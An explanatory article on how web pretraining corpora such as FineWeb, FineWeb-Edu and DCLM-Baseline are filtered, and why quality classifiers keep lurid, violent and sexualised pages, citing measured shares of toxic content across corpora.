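# Sensational and sexualised content in high-quality web training data, and why quality filtering does not remove it

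## What is high-quality web text, and how is it selected?

Language models learn mainly from text that companies and researchers collect from the public web. Most of the raw web is useless for this purpose because it consists of things like spam, menus, error messages and the same press release repeated on dozens of sites. Developers therefore filter the pages, train on what remains, and call it "high-quality" data. The filters remove a lot of junk, but because of what they check for, they also let through lurid accounts of violence, pornographic headlines and descriptions that reduce people to sexual objects.

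A hypothetical page on a regional newspaper's website reports on a murder trial. The story has full paragraphs, correct grammar and a clear account of the evidence. The headline advertises "horrifying" details that the story barely contains. Below the story are links to other sites, each with a sexual teaser about some actress's holiday photos. Would a training corpus keep this page?

Some would probably keep it and others drop it, and the headline and links would have very little effect on the decision.

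### Pretraining and Common Crawl

A pretraining corpus is the large text collection from which a language model first learns to predict text. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each point in the corpus, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Training treats the teaser under the crime story the same way as the sentence about the forensic evidence, so the model learns to predict both if both are in the corpus.

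Few groups crawl the web themselves. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit has run since 2007 and adds to every month or two. The April 2024 crawl alone held 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, a technical report from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. That is too many for people to read, so developers use quality filters, which are rules or models that keep the pages they rate as useful for training and drop the rest.

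### The FineWeb pipeline, step by step

FineWeb is a convenient corpus for following the page because its makers at Hugging Face published every step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) also explains how they chose the steps. They trained small models that were identical except for one change in the data, then compared their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as general knowledge and common sense. If a change raised the scores without discarding too much text, they usually kept it. They trained more than 70 models this way.

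The pipeline first checks the page's address against a site blocklist, a list of web addresses whose pages it drops before examining their text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* uses a blocklist from a university in Toulouse to remove adult sites and, according to its dataset card, also searches addresses for telltale word fragments. The crime story is on a newspaper's domain, so it passes this check. Its teaser links may point to sites on the blocklist, but the pipeline checks only the page's own address.

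The next step is text extraction. Common Crawl stores the full code of each page, and an extraction program has to separate the main text from the menus, cookie notices and advertising. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies with the output of two extraction programs. The supplied files were about twice as long, mostly because they kept more of the material surrounding the main text. The program that FineWeb uses was the stricter of the two, and the other kept about 10% more text. A strip of teaser links may therefore be removed from one corpus but survive in another. The same is true of headlines. In one sample printed in the paper, an old newspaper listing, both programs dropped the headline and the supplied file kept it.

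A small language classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline drops anything that scores below 0.65.

After that come the repetition and quality rules, which are really rules about the shape of a text. One group comes from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, and covers such things as the number of words, the presence of common function words and the amount of repetition. Another comes from C4, a corpus from 2019, and removes lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, and pages that are too short or contain placeholder text. Penedo and colleagues then added three rules of their own. They took two versions of the same old crawl, one of which produced better models than the other, measured over fifty statistics on both, and looked for thresholds that separated them. The surviving rules drop a page

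- if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- if at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines, or
- if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. A strip of ten short links counts slightly against the crime story under rules like these, but the story's twenty paragraphs of decent prose easily outweigh it.

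FineWeb drew on two earlier datasets, C4 and MassiveText, which each had a separate step for filtering content. The original C4 dropped any page that contained a word from a list of banned words, and MassiveText used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages. Penedo and colleagues adopted the rules about form from both datasets but left out these content steps, relying on the address check instead.

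Deduplication removes near-copies. The pipeline breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run into a number. It keeps the smallest number from each function and splits the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, each function gives them the same smallest number with probability *s*, so the chance of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is 77% for pages that are 75% alike and 98.8% for pages that are 85% alike. The pipeline then keeps one random page from each cluster of copies.

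One might expect this to thin out a murder story that forty newspapers took from the same news agency, and within a single crawl it does. Across crawls it doesn't. Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating all 96 crawls together, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones, and found almost no benefit over no deduplication at all. What remained of the old crawls was worse than what had gone, with more advertising and more incoherent keyword lists. So they deduplicated each crawl separately, and a story that stays online for years can enter the corpus once for every crawl that picked it up. (The paper's main text puts this step before the C4 and custom rules, while the dataset card puts it after them. The crime story passes either way.)

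Last, the pipeline masks some personal data by replacing email addresses and public IP addresses with placeholders. It does not mask phone numbers, because the patterns that find them also match too many other numbers. It has no rule for names, so a murder victim's name stays in the text.

The result in 2024 was 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Hugging Face has since added crawls up to June 2025, bringing the total to more than 18.5 trillion. The address check is the only step that targets sexual material, and the makers acknowledge that "a significant number of documents" with toxic or harmful content remain.

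### FineWeb-Edu: rating pages for teaching value

All of those rules are crude compared with what a language model can do with a page, and later corpora rely heavily on models to choose their text. A quality classifier is a model trained to score each page for quality. The two common ways to build one differ in where the definition of "good" text comes from.

For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb, the standard of quality came from another model's ratings. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, to rate 460,000 random pages from one crawl for educational value, building up a score from 0 to 5 point by point. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, "even if it includes some irrelevant or non-academic content like advertisements". It earns a second if it touches on matters relevant to education,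 however superficially or untidily. The third requires a coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, and the last two go to pages that resemble a good textbook chapter for children. Penedo and colleagues chose the school-level wording to stop the model from favouring abstracts of scientific papers.

Running a model of that size over 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate it. They used an existing program to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for related texts, and fitted a simple formula that predicts the rating from those numbers. They trained it on 410,000 of the rated pages and held back 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb with this classifier still took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

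The pipeline rounds the classifier's decimal score to a whole number and keeps pages that score 3 or more. The effective threshold is therefore about 2.5, and the published data on Hugging Face includes pages with raw scores as low as 2.52. This filter removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier has an F1 score of 82% on the held-back pages. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pages a filter selects that are truly of the kind it targets, such as harmful pages, and recall is the share of all such pages that it selects. Here the target is educational pages, as rated by Llama 3, so the 82% measures how well the small model copies the large one, not whether the large one's ratings were right. There is some reason to doubt those ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz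 (2026) had people apply the same rating instructions to 100 pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. However, the pages were chosen because their scores shifted most when a model rewrote them in an encyclopaedic style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

FineWeb-Edu clearly succeeded by the standard its makers chose, which was benchmark performance. Small models trained on it scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 33% for models trained on FineWeb, and 57% against 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A stricter threshold raised scores further on tests of knowledge but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, so the researchers kept the threshold at 3.

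The crime story would probably fail here. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 100,000 random FineWeb pages with this classifier and the average was only 1.19, so most pages fail. But if the newspaper put the same headline and strip of links around a clear explanation of how DNA evidence works, that page could well reach 3, because the criteria allow some extraneous material at that level and none of them concerns sex or violence.

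### Classifiers that reward likeness to chosen texts

In the older way of building a quality classifier, developers pick a reference set of texts to represent good writing and train the classifier to tell these texts apart from ordinary web pages. A new page then scores well if it resembles the reference set.

OpenAI trained a classifier on good and bad examples to filter web pages for GPT-3. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes, the good examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. OpenAI then kept most of the high-scoring pages and a few that looked unlike the good examples. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), the filter discarded about 98.7% of the data.

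Li and colleagues changed the reference set for their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Half of their 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The rest were questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer. The bad examples were 200,000 random web pages. The classifier is very simple and scores each page from its words and word pairs. The team kept the top 10% of pages, which gave 3.8 trillion tokens. Models trained on pages selected with this reference set averaged 41.0 across 22 benchmark tasks, compared with 37.5 for an imitation of GPT-3's reference set and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone.

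So chatty explanations were better examples of "quality" than encyclopaedias and books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the pages that a classifier trained on the same material scored highest and lowest, and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not questions and answers. If so, DCLM-Baseline might well drop the crime story, but it would also drop a sober report of the same trial.

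Both methods are still commonly used. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call classifier-based filtering a cornerstone of prominent datasets and list Llama 3 and SmolLM3 among the models that rely on it. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with one based on a model's ratings of educational value.

### Sensational, sexualised and fetishising text

Neither kind of score has a category for what is wrong with the headline or the links, so it helps to fix some terms.

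Sensationalism means choosing or wording a story to arouse more shock or curiosity than is needed to inform the reader. Violence alone does not make a page sensational. A court report may state the cause of death to inform readers, but it becomes sensational if it includes the line "what he did next will haunt you" and then describes the wounds at length.

Sexualised content ranges from explicit pornography to descriptions that present people mainly as sexual objects. A mild example, which need not contain any rude words, is a profile of a tennis player that describes her legs for two paragraphs before mentioning her results.

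Fetishising language is sexualised description that treats a group trait, such as ethnicity or age, as the object of desire. For example, an advertisement might recommend women of one nationality as "exotic" and "obedient". When Penedo and colleagues counted which words appear together in FineWeb, they found weak associations in related areas, linking "dating" and "singles" with the names of religions, and "young" with "women". Such counts can't distinguish an ordinary dating site for Jewish singles from one that treats Jewishness as the attraction.

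Pages also differ in stance. A reporting page recounts a harmful act or statement without endorsing it, as the body of the invented crime story does. Some researchers call pages that discuss a harmful subject "topical" and pages that are themselves harmful "toxic". The invented page is hard to filter because its body is topical, the text around the body is arguably toxic, and most filters have to keep or drop the whole page. These filters include toxicity classifiers, which are models trained to detect insulting, obscene, threatening or sexually explicit text.

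### Two meanings of "clean"

People who call a corpus clean may mean that models trained on it perform better, or that it contains less harmful material. The filters above mostly serve the first goal. Hugging Face says in its technical report that "high quality" is not well defined, and that its filtering removes data that lowers the model's performance, which it "thus" deems to be of lower quality. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) likewise lists the removal of toxic or explicit content separately from quality filtering.

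The two goals often mean removing the same pages. Pages of pornographic keywords, for example, are badly written as well as harmful, and a rule against repetition will catch many of them. But the goals can also conflict. Hugging Face deliberately avoided toxicity classifiers for FineWeb because they tend to mark text about particular social identities as toxic when it isn't. For a related reason, it avoided scoring text by its similarity to a source such as Wikipedia, which removes too much text in some dialects.

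Li and colleagues did try one filter that selected for both quality and safety. They had a language model judge whether each page was well structured, informative and "free from harmful content", and kept the pages with the best answers. On their benchmark average it scored 28.6, compared with 27.5 without it and 30.2 for the simple likeness classifier, which does not check for harm. The harm question may not explain the lower score, because the two filters differ in almost everything else. Because only benchmark results counted, Li and colleagues built their corpus with the likeness classifier, which also needs less compute. They list safety as one area where others should extend the work.

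## How much sexual and violent material is left after filtering?

In FineWeb, about one page in 110 contains sexual material that researchers at Microsoft class as toxic. About one in 26 deals with hate or violence, and most of those report or discuss violence without promoting it. These figures come from *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), which compares the raw web with two filtered corpora.

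Mendu and colleagues took a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label them. Their prompt describes five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. The model labels each page safe, topical or toxic for each kind of harm, so the same page can be counted under more than one.

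Whether a page is topical or toxic depends on whether it promotes the harm. Under sexual content, "topical" includes clinical advice on sexual health, nudity in art and lessons about consent, while "toxic" includes graphic, exploitative material and text that normalises non-consensual acts. Under hate and violence, news reports of violent events are topical, and a toxic page must do something such as stir up racial hatred, endorse terrorism or harass someone. Goriness doesn't affect the label, so a murder story that describes the wounds for ten paragraphs is still topical if the writer doesn't approve of the murder.

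| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, toxic | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Sexual, topical | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match its results table. The figures here are from the table. The model agreed with human experts much more closely on toxic sexual pages than on toxic hateful or violent ones, so the figures for sexual content are more reliable.

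### Less pornography, but about as many racy descriptions

Filtering removes a lot of sexual material. The toxic share in FineWeb is less than half that of the raw crawl, and in C4 it is less than a quarter. Mendu and colleagues attribute the low figures in both corpora to keyword filters, but only C4 applied a word list to the text itself, which may explain its lower share. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because these are separate samples, not the same pages before and after filtering. C4 dates from 2019, whereas FineWeb draws on more than ten years of crawls.

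FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens. If the 0.9% of pages affected are of average length, they contain 0.009 × 15 trillion = 135 billion tokens, about a tenth of the size of FineWeb-Edu.

The assumption about length could be quite wrong. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which extends the FineWeb recipe to more than a thousand languages. One machine-generated content farm made up 5.3% of the pages but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were more than twice the average length. FineWeb's toxic sexual pages would hold around 300 billion tokens if they were equally long, and far fewer than 135 billion if they were mostly short captions.

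The sexual material left after filtering is also less often explicit. Mendu and colleagues put explicit pornography at 78% in Common Crawl, whereas in C4 and FineWeb 52% was "subtler", such as racy descriptions that sexualise people. The paper calls the 78% a share of "overall toxic content", but this can't be right, because sexual pages make up only about 54% of the toxic pages in its table. The figure is presumably a share of the toxic sexual pages.

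On that reading, explicit pornography fell from about 1.7% of pages in the raw crawl (78% of 2.2%) to at most about 0.4% in FineWeb (48% of 0.9%). The rest of the toxic sexual category stayed at about 0.5% of pages. These figures are rough and assume that the 52% holds for FineWeb on its own, but they suggest that someone reading random pages of FineWeb would meet far less pornography than on the raw web and about as many leering descriptions of people.

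### Violent pages become more common

The share of toxic violence doesn't fall after filtering. It is 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in both filtered corpora, though rounding and labelling errors could account for much of the difference. The share of topical violence nearly triples, from 1.2% in Common Crawl to 3.5% in FineWeb.

Filters only remove pages, so a topic's share of the data can rise only if pages on other topics are removed at a higher rate. Mendu and colleagues ran a topic classifier over the samples and found relatively more shopping sites in Common Crawl, and more news, health, law and "people and society" in C4 and FineWeb. They attribute the loss of shopping pages to the quality filters. This makes sense because the rules check line length and punctuation, and product listings have shorter lines and less punctuation than news reports, which are mostly full sentences.

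Suppose 12 of every 1,000 pages report on violence. If a filter removes 650 of the 1,000, mainly shops and spam, and keeps all 12, their share rises from 1.2% to 3.4% (12 of 350). The corpus contains no more violence than before, but violent pages make up nearly three times as large a share of the data a model is trained on.

By the same arithmetic, 3.5% of FineWeb is about 525 billion tokens. The label covers both sober and lurid court reports without distinguishing between them.

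Across all five kinds of harm, FineWeb is barely cleaner than the raw crawl, with 3.9% of its pages toxic compared with 4.1%. A rise in toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, from 0.9% to 1.6%, offsets about half of the fall in sexual pages, and smaller rises in the other three categories offset most of the rest. Most of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm are about extreme dieting or suicidal ideation.

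### An earlier count points the same way

The first attempt to measure such material in Common Crawl was much cruder. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020, leaving 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They counted terms from a list drawn from adult websites. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of pages, and ten or more appeared on 0.73%.

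Luccioni and Viviano also tested a quality filter that was popular at the time. It uses a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, to measure each page's perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts the text. Pages with low perplexity resemble the training text. They split their sample into three equal parts by perplexity and compared the third with the lowest scores to the whole sample.

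| Share of pages with | Whole sample | High-quality third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more sexual terms | 2.36% | 1.81% |
| 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% |
| 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% |

Pages with many sexual terms are almost absent from the high-quality third. But pages with just one or two such terms are more common there than in the whole sample, at 1.39% against 1.00% (the first row minus the second). Some of these pages must be harmless, since an article on contraception could easily use a word from the list. Still, the pattern matches FineWeb, where filtering removes the densest pornography but leaves milder material.

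Filtering hardly changed the share of pages flagged as hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano ran three detectors on the whole sample and on its high-quality third. The flagged share fell from 6.38% to 6.19% with one detector and from 4.02% to 3.47% with another, but rose from 5.24% to 5.77% with the last. Many of the pages flagged by the last detector were adult pages describing violent acts towards particular ethnic groups, so counting sexual content and hate separately may miss what is worst about a page.

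### French, German, Italian and Slovak

Mendu and colleagues studied only English. Two studies of FineWeb2 cover other languages, but neither gives a comparable figure. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that its pipeline begins with the same kind of adult-site blocklist as the English one, so whatever these studies found had already got past the blocklist.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a full-text index of the French, German, Italian and Swiss German parts, as filtered by SwissAI, a Swiss project to train an open language model. The index let them search all of this text for a word in about a second or less, instead of relying on a sample. They looked up slurs, curse words and other abusive terms from a published dictionary. Exact searches found an average of about 5,300 matches per term in German and Italian, and 4,500 in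 French. The true numbers may be higher, because the search program stops counting at 10,000 by default, and the averages for the loosest searches were just below that.

These counts show that abusive words are easy to find, but not what share of pages is harmful. The top results of one German search, for a rude way of saying "shut up", included a joke encyclopedia, a collection of sayings and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. They also included a page of keyword spam on a domain with an openly pornographic name, which the blocklist had evidently missed. Altemir Marinas and colleagues present this as an initial case study, and their dictionary covers abusive rather than sexual language.

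The Slovak audit is more precise. Šuppa and colleagues had an AI agent look for systematic defects in 26.5 million pages and write a test for each one it found. Three of the tests picked out overlapping groups of adult spam, making up 0.39%, 0.36% and 0.20% of the corpus. All three groups fall within the 0.39% of pages that contain at least three words from a profanity list, so together they amount to at most about 103,000 pages. A native speaker read 51 pages from these groups without knowing where they came from, and judged 46 to be junk or not properly Slovak.

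The spam peaks around 2020. It makes up 0.53% of the older pages but only 0.06% of those from the eight most recent crawls. However, the audit measured how many of the selected pages were bad, not how many bad pages the tests missed, so the drop may only mean that newer spam looks different and the tests miss it. The tests count rude words, so they would also miss a racy profile written in polite language.

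### After a quality classifier

Many developers also apply a quality classifier to corpora like FineWeb, and the amount of sexual material left depends heavily on which classifier they use.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, using small classifiers trained to imitate a large Llama model. The team then scored the corpus with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, kept roughly the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from each, and examined how the mix of topics and formats had changed.

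| Share of the corpus | Before | Selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Selected by DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Entertainment, including celebrities | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The 1.1% adult share before selection is close to the 0.9% that Mendu and colleagues found in FineWeb, although the two teams used different corpora and definitions. The educational classifier removes nearly all of the adult content. The DCLM classifier slightly raises the adult share and nearly triples the share of creative writing, which may include erotic stories.

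The educational classifier keeps a much larger share of crime pages than of pornographic ones. With the DCLM classifier, the share of news articles falls by more than half while the share of crime and law pages stays about level, so more of the remaining crime pages are probably discussions, essays or stories. The early filters therefore cause the shift towards news that Mendu and colleagues found, and a classifier can partly reverse it.

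The 0.0% for adult pages is rounded, so they could still make up almost 0.05% of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, or nearly 650 million tokens. More importantly, each page is labelled with only its most prominent topic. The invented crime story would be labelled crime and law, and its strip of sexual teasers would not be counted.

Researchers who have inspected pages mostly support the view that the educational score filters out pornography. For *Fanar* (2025), an Arabic AI platform, the developers first removed offensive and adult pages with a dedicated tool, then scored the rest using FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt. Among the low-scoring pages, they found adult content that the tool had missed.

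But not all high-scoring pages are harmless. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated the pages of FineWeb-Edu for harm so they could rewrite the harmful ones. One of the original pages they print comes from an online picture gallery. It has a short caption to a postcard of a 1920 lynching, a remark that such postcards were popular souvenirs, the name of a gallery category for lynchings and massacres, and an invitation to join the conversation. The caption is factual, and the page is probably topical by the standard of Mendu and colleagues. But the page shows little more than dead bodies, with almost no explanation, and it still passed the filter as educational.

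A looser version of FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with a score of 2 or more. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of it for a derogatory word for some transgender people. They found articles criticising the word, an investment firm with a similar name, and a page from a wiki for incels, an online subculture known for its hostility to women.

Some developers now sort their data by topic before choosing what to train on. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models, divided a pool of 8 trillion tokens into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and each topic into 20 quality tiers. The developers could then set each topic's share of the final mix. However, the tiers only rank pages against others on the same topic, so a page in the top tier of adult content is only better than other adult pages.

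### Nobody has counted sensationalism

None of the five categories used by Mendu and colleagues covers sensationalism, and there seems to be no corpus-wide count of sensational pages. The closest figure is the 3.5% of FineWeb pages classed as topical for hate and violence. It is a poor substitute because it includes sober reporting and history, and leaves out sensational stories about celebrity divorces or miracle cures, for example.

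Newer labelling projects have the same gap. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) provides over three billion page annotations covering several major corpora. Each page gets values for 18 properties, including writing quality, commercial bias and a five-level rating for content safety. There is no separate property for sensationalism or fetishising language, though the safety rating might at best cover the latter.

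Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to measuring sensationalism in web data. The largest of the three labelling models that Idahl and colleagues trained can label a million pages in about ten hours on a single H100 chip. Someone would first need to write a definition of sensationalism that people can apply consistently, have people label enough examples to check a model against, and train a similar model to apply the definition. That model could then label a sample as large as the one Mendu and colleagues took from FineWeb in less than a day.

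These percentages don't measure how much of the text is sexual, and labelling whole pages wouldn't fix that, because a page counts once whether it is pornographic throughout or has one sexualised sentence in an otherwise ordinary profile. No figure has been published for the strips of teaser links under news stories, which may be the most common form of sexualised content on respectable sites.

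## Why can a page score high on quality and still carry it?

A lurid or sexual page can get a high quality score because the score measures likeness to a reference set or teaching value. Sexual material lowers the score only when it comes with something the score measures, such as bad writing or a subject that schools don't teach. Pornography often has these traits, which is why some quality filters remove so much of it.

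### What the scores calculate

A likeness classifier learns from two piles of text, the reference set and ordinary web pages. Let *R*(*x*) be the probability of drawing a page like *x* from the reference set, and *W*(*x*) the probability of drawing one from the web. For an ideal classifier that sees equal amounts of both, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score as

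*s*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / (*R*(*x*) + *W*(*x*)).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still lists the DCLM classifier's score among its signals for web pages. It defines the score as the probability that a page belongs to the high-quality class.

The ranking depends only on the ratio of *R* to *W*. Suppose recipes make up 4% of both the reference set and the web, while chess problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 and chess problems score 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91, even though the reference set contains four times as many recipes. If racy celebrity profiles make up 0.2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.67, which makes raciness a mild sign of quality.

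Nait Saada and colleagues checked whether such filters select pages that resemble the reference set. They filtered a large web corpus with several different reference sets, made the filter stricter in steps, and trained a small model on each selection. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference texts only up to a point, and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference texts less well than a model trained on unfiltered data.

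The formula lets a page score well by being unlike the ordinary web, and most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding the ordinary web's junk. When the team divided one reference set into tenths by score, models trained on stricter selections kept getting better on the top tenth and much worse on the bottom tenth. In effect, the classifier ignores the reference texts that look like ordinary web pages. So a developer who finds nothing sexual in the reference set can't conclude that the selected pages will be equally free of sexual content.

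The filter also keeps the pages above the cutoff in the same proportions to each other as on the web, because it only drops pages. If well-written erotica clears the cutoff, all of it comes in, however little the reference set contained. Importance sampling instead redraws web pages so that the selection as a whole matches the reference set, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that it produces models that predict the reference texts better. However, it doesn't bring the same gains on benchmarks.

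The educational score works differently. If *e*(*x*) is the page's embedding, the classifier calculates

*t*(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and *b* is a constant. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that *t*(*x*) comes as close as possible to the ratings that Llama 3 gave to the sample pages.

If Llama tended to rate lurid pages low, the classifier's weights will reflect that. But Hugging Face's instructions told Llama to add points for educational value and didn't tell it to deduct any for faults, so a page that earns its three points keeps them even if it contains a sexual teaser.

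*Follow the Gradient* (2026) includes another scale from 0 to 5, on which a language model rates how unsafe a text is. A text with no adult themes or violence gets 0, one with "suggestive or explicit adult themes, non-graphic sexual content" or moderate violence gets 3, and graphic adult content involving illegal activities gets 5. A page with a clear explanation of DNA evidence above a strip of sexual teasers could plausibly get a 3 on both scales. The scales measure different properties, and finding out how closely their scores correlate would require scoring the same pages on both.

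### Good form raises the score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the most direct test of what the educational score responds to. They had a large language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

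| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract puts the FineWeb-Edu figure at about 7%.)

A rise of 0.3 is too small to lift the average page above the cutoff, but 6% is a lot for a filter that lets through only about 8% of FineWeb. In a second test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

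Some of the rise may be justified, because a model that tidies up a page may also remove clutter and put the explanation in a sensible order, which would make the page better for teaching. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some of the rewrites must contain errors, and they didn't look at lurid pages separately. But the experiment shows that presentation alone changes the score, so a violent or sexual story in neat, encyclopaedic paragraphs will probably score higher than the same story told badly.

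The DCLM classifier also responds strongly to form. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 questions and their answers from three standard AI benchmarks among 99,965 FineWeb pages, then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from two of the benchmarks, which cover general knowledge and school mathematics, in the top 5%. Godey and colleagues suggest that it favours a short question followed by a direct answer and some brief reasoning because its reference set has that form. Their own classifier, trained on ratings of general quality, did not boost the questions in this way.

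The classifier gives high scores to questions followed by concise answers. Godey and colleagues worried that this would expose models to test answers in advance, but it could also help sexual material pass the filter, such as an explicit question on an advice forum with a concise reply. This may partly explain why Wettig and colleagues found slightly more adult content after DCLM filtering than before.

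Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a likeness classifier's scores measure quality, even in the limited sense of good form. If one set of texts is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should do better even on dirty text than a model trained on the dirty set, because clean text is easier to learn from. This was true when they mixed clean and dirty documents in known proportions, but not for sets that a likeness classifier had ranked from good to bad. They conclude that the score measures something more limited than quality, closer to similarity of style or subject.

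### Reference sets that contain the material

Some reference sets include material that people might expect a quality filter to remove. Books are the clearest example, because published novels are well edited and many contain sex scenes and murders.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured this in two corpora that were standard at the time, C4 (in a version without its word list) and the Pile (a mixture of 22 sources such as books, research papers and code). It scored each document for quality with the classifier Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, and for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used classifier trained on comments from online forums.

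Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores, although one would expect toxic documents to be badly written. However, documents that the classifier rated as high quality differed little from those it rated as low quality in profanity, toxicity or sexual explicitness.

Books in the Pile were more profane, toxic and sexual than the rest of the corpus, and they also scored higher on quality. Longpre and colleagues think books may also explain why highly toxic documents were longer than average, by a factor of 2.5 in C4 and 3.5 in the Pile. Those documents were also more than four times as sexually explicit as the average in both corpora.

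Google's classifier learned what quality is from Wikipedia, a few selected websites and books, so its high score for books is somewhat circular. Including novels in the reference set lets sensational and sexualised material through, because the classifier learns to favour whatever distinguishes novels from ordinary web pages and is not trained to exclude sex scenes. The same classifier gave low scores to biomedical papers, other academic writing and code.

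These results are about older classifiers. Li and colleagues put no books in the reference set for DCLM, and FineWeb-Edu has no reference set. The Longpre figures also depend on what Perspective classifies as toxic, and Perspective wrongly flags some neutral text as toxic.

Links from Reddit are another common source of "good" text. OpenWebText, an open imitation of the WebText collection that OpenAI used for GPT-3's filter, consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Upvotes show that a link interested people, and people are often interested in gruesome crimes and celebrities' bodies. Longpre and colleagues mention that researchers took toxic passages from OpenWebText to test language models.

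For its first LLaMA model, Meta chose pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. These can be sensational too, because a murder case famous enough for a Wikipedia article will usually have newspaper reports among its references, and some of them will have lurid headlines.

By the formula above, lurid gossip raises a page's score only if it is more common in the reference set than on the web. If it is equally common in both, it doesn't affect the ranking, and if it is rarer, it lowers the score. Books are therefore a more convincing explanation than Reddit links, because a sex scene in polished prose looks much less like the average web page than a gossip story does.

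### Small penalties

Sexual material may lower a page's score, but not by enough for the filter to remove the page. The DCLM classifier gives each word and word pair a learned set of numbers and averages them over the page, so 100 words that lower the score have little influence among 1,000 that raise it.

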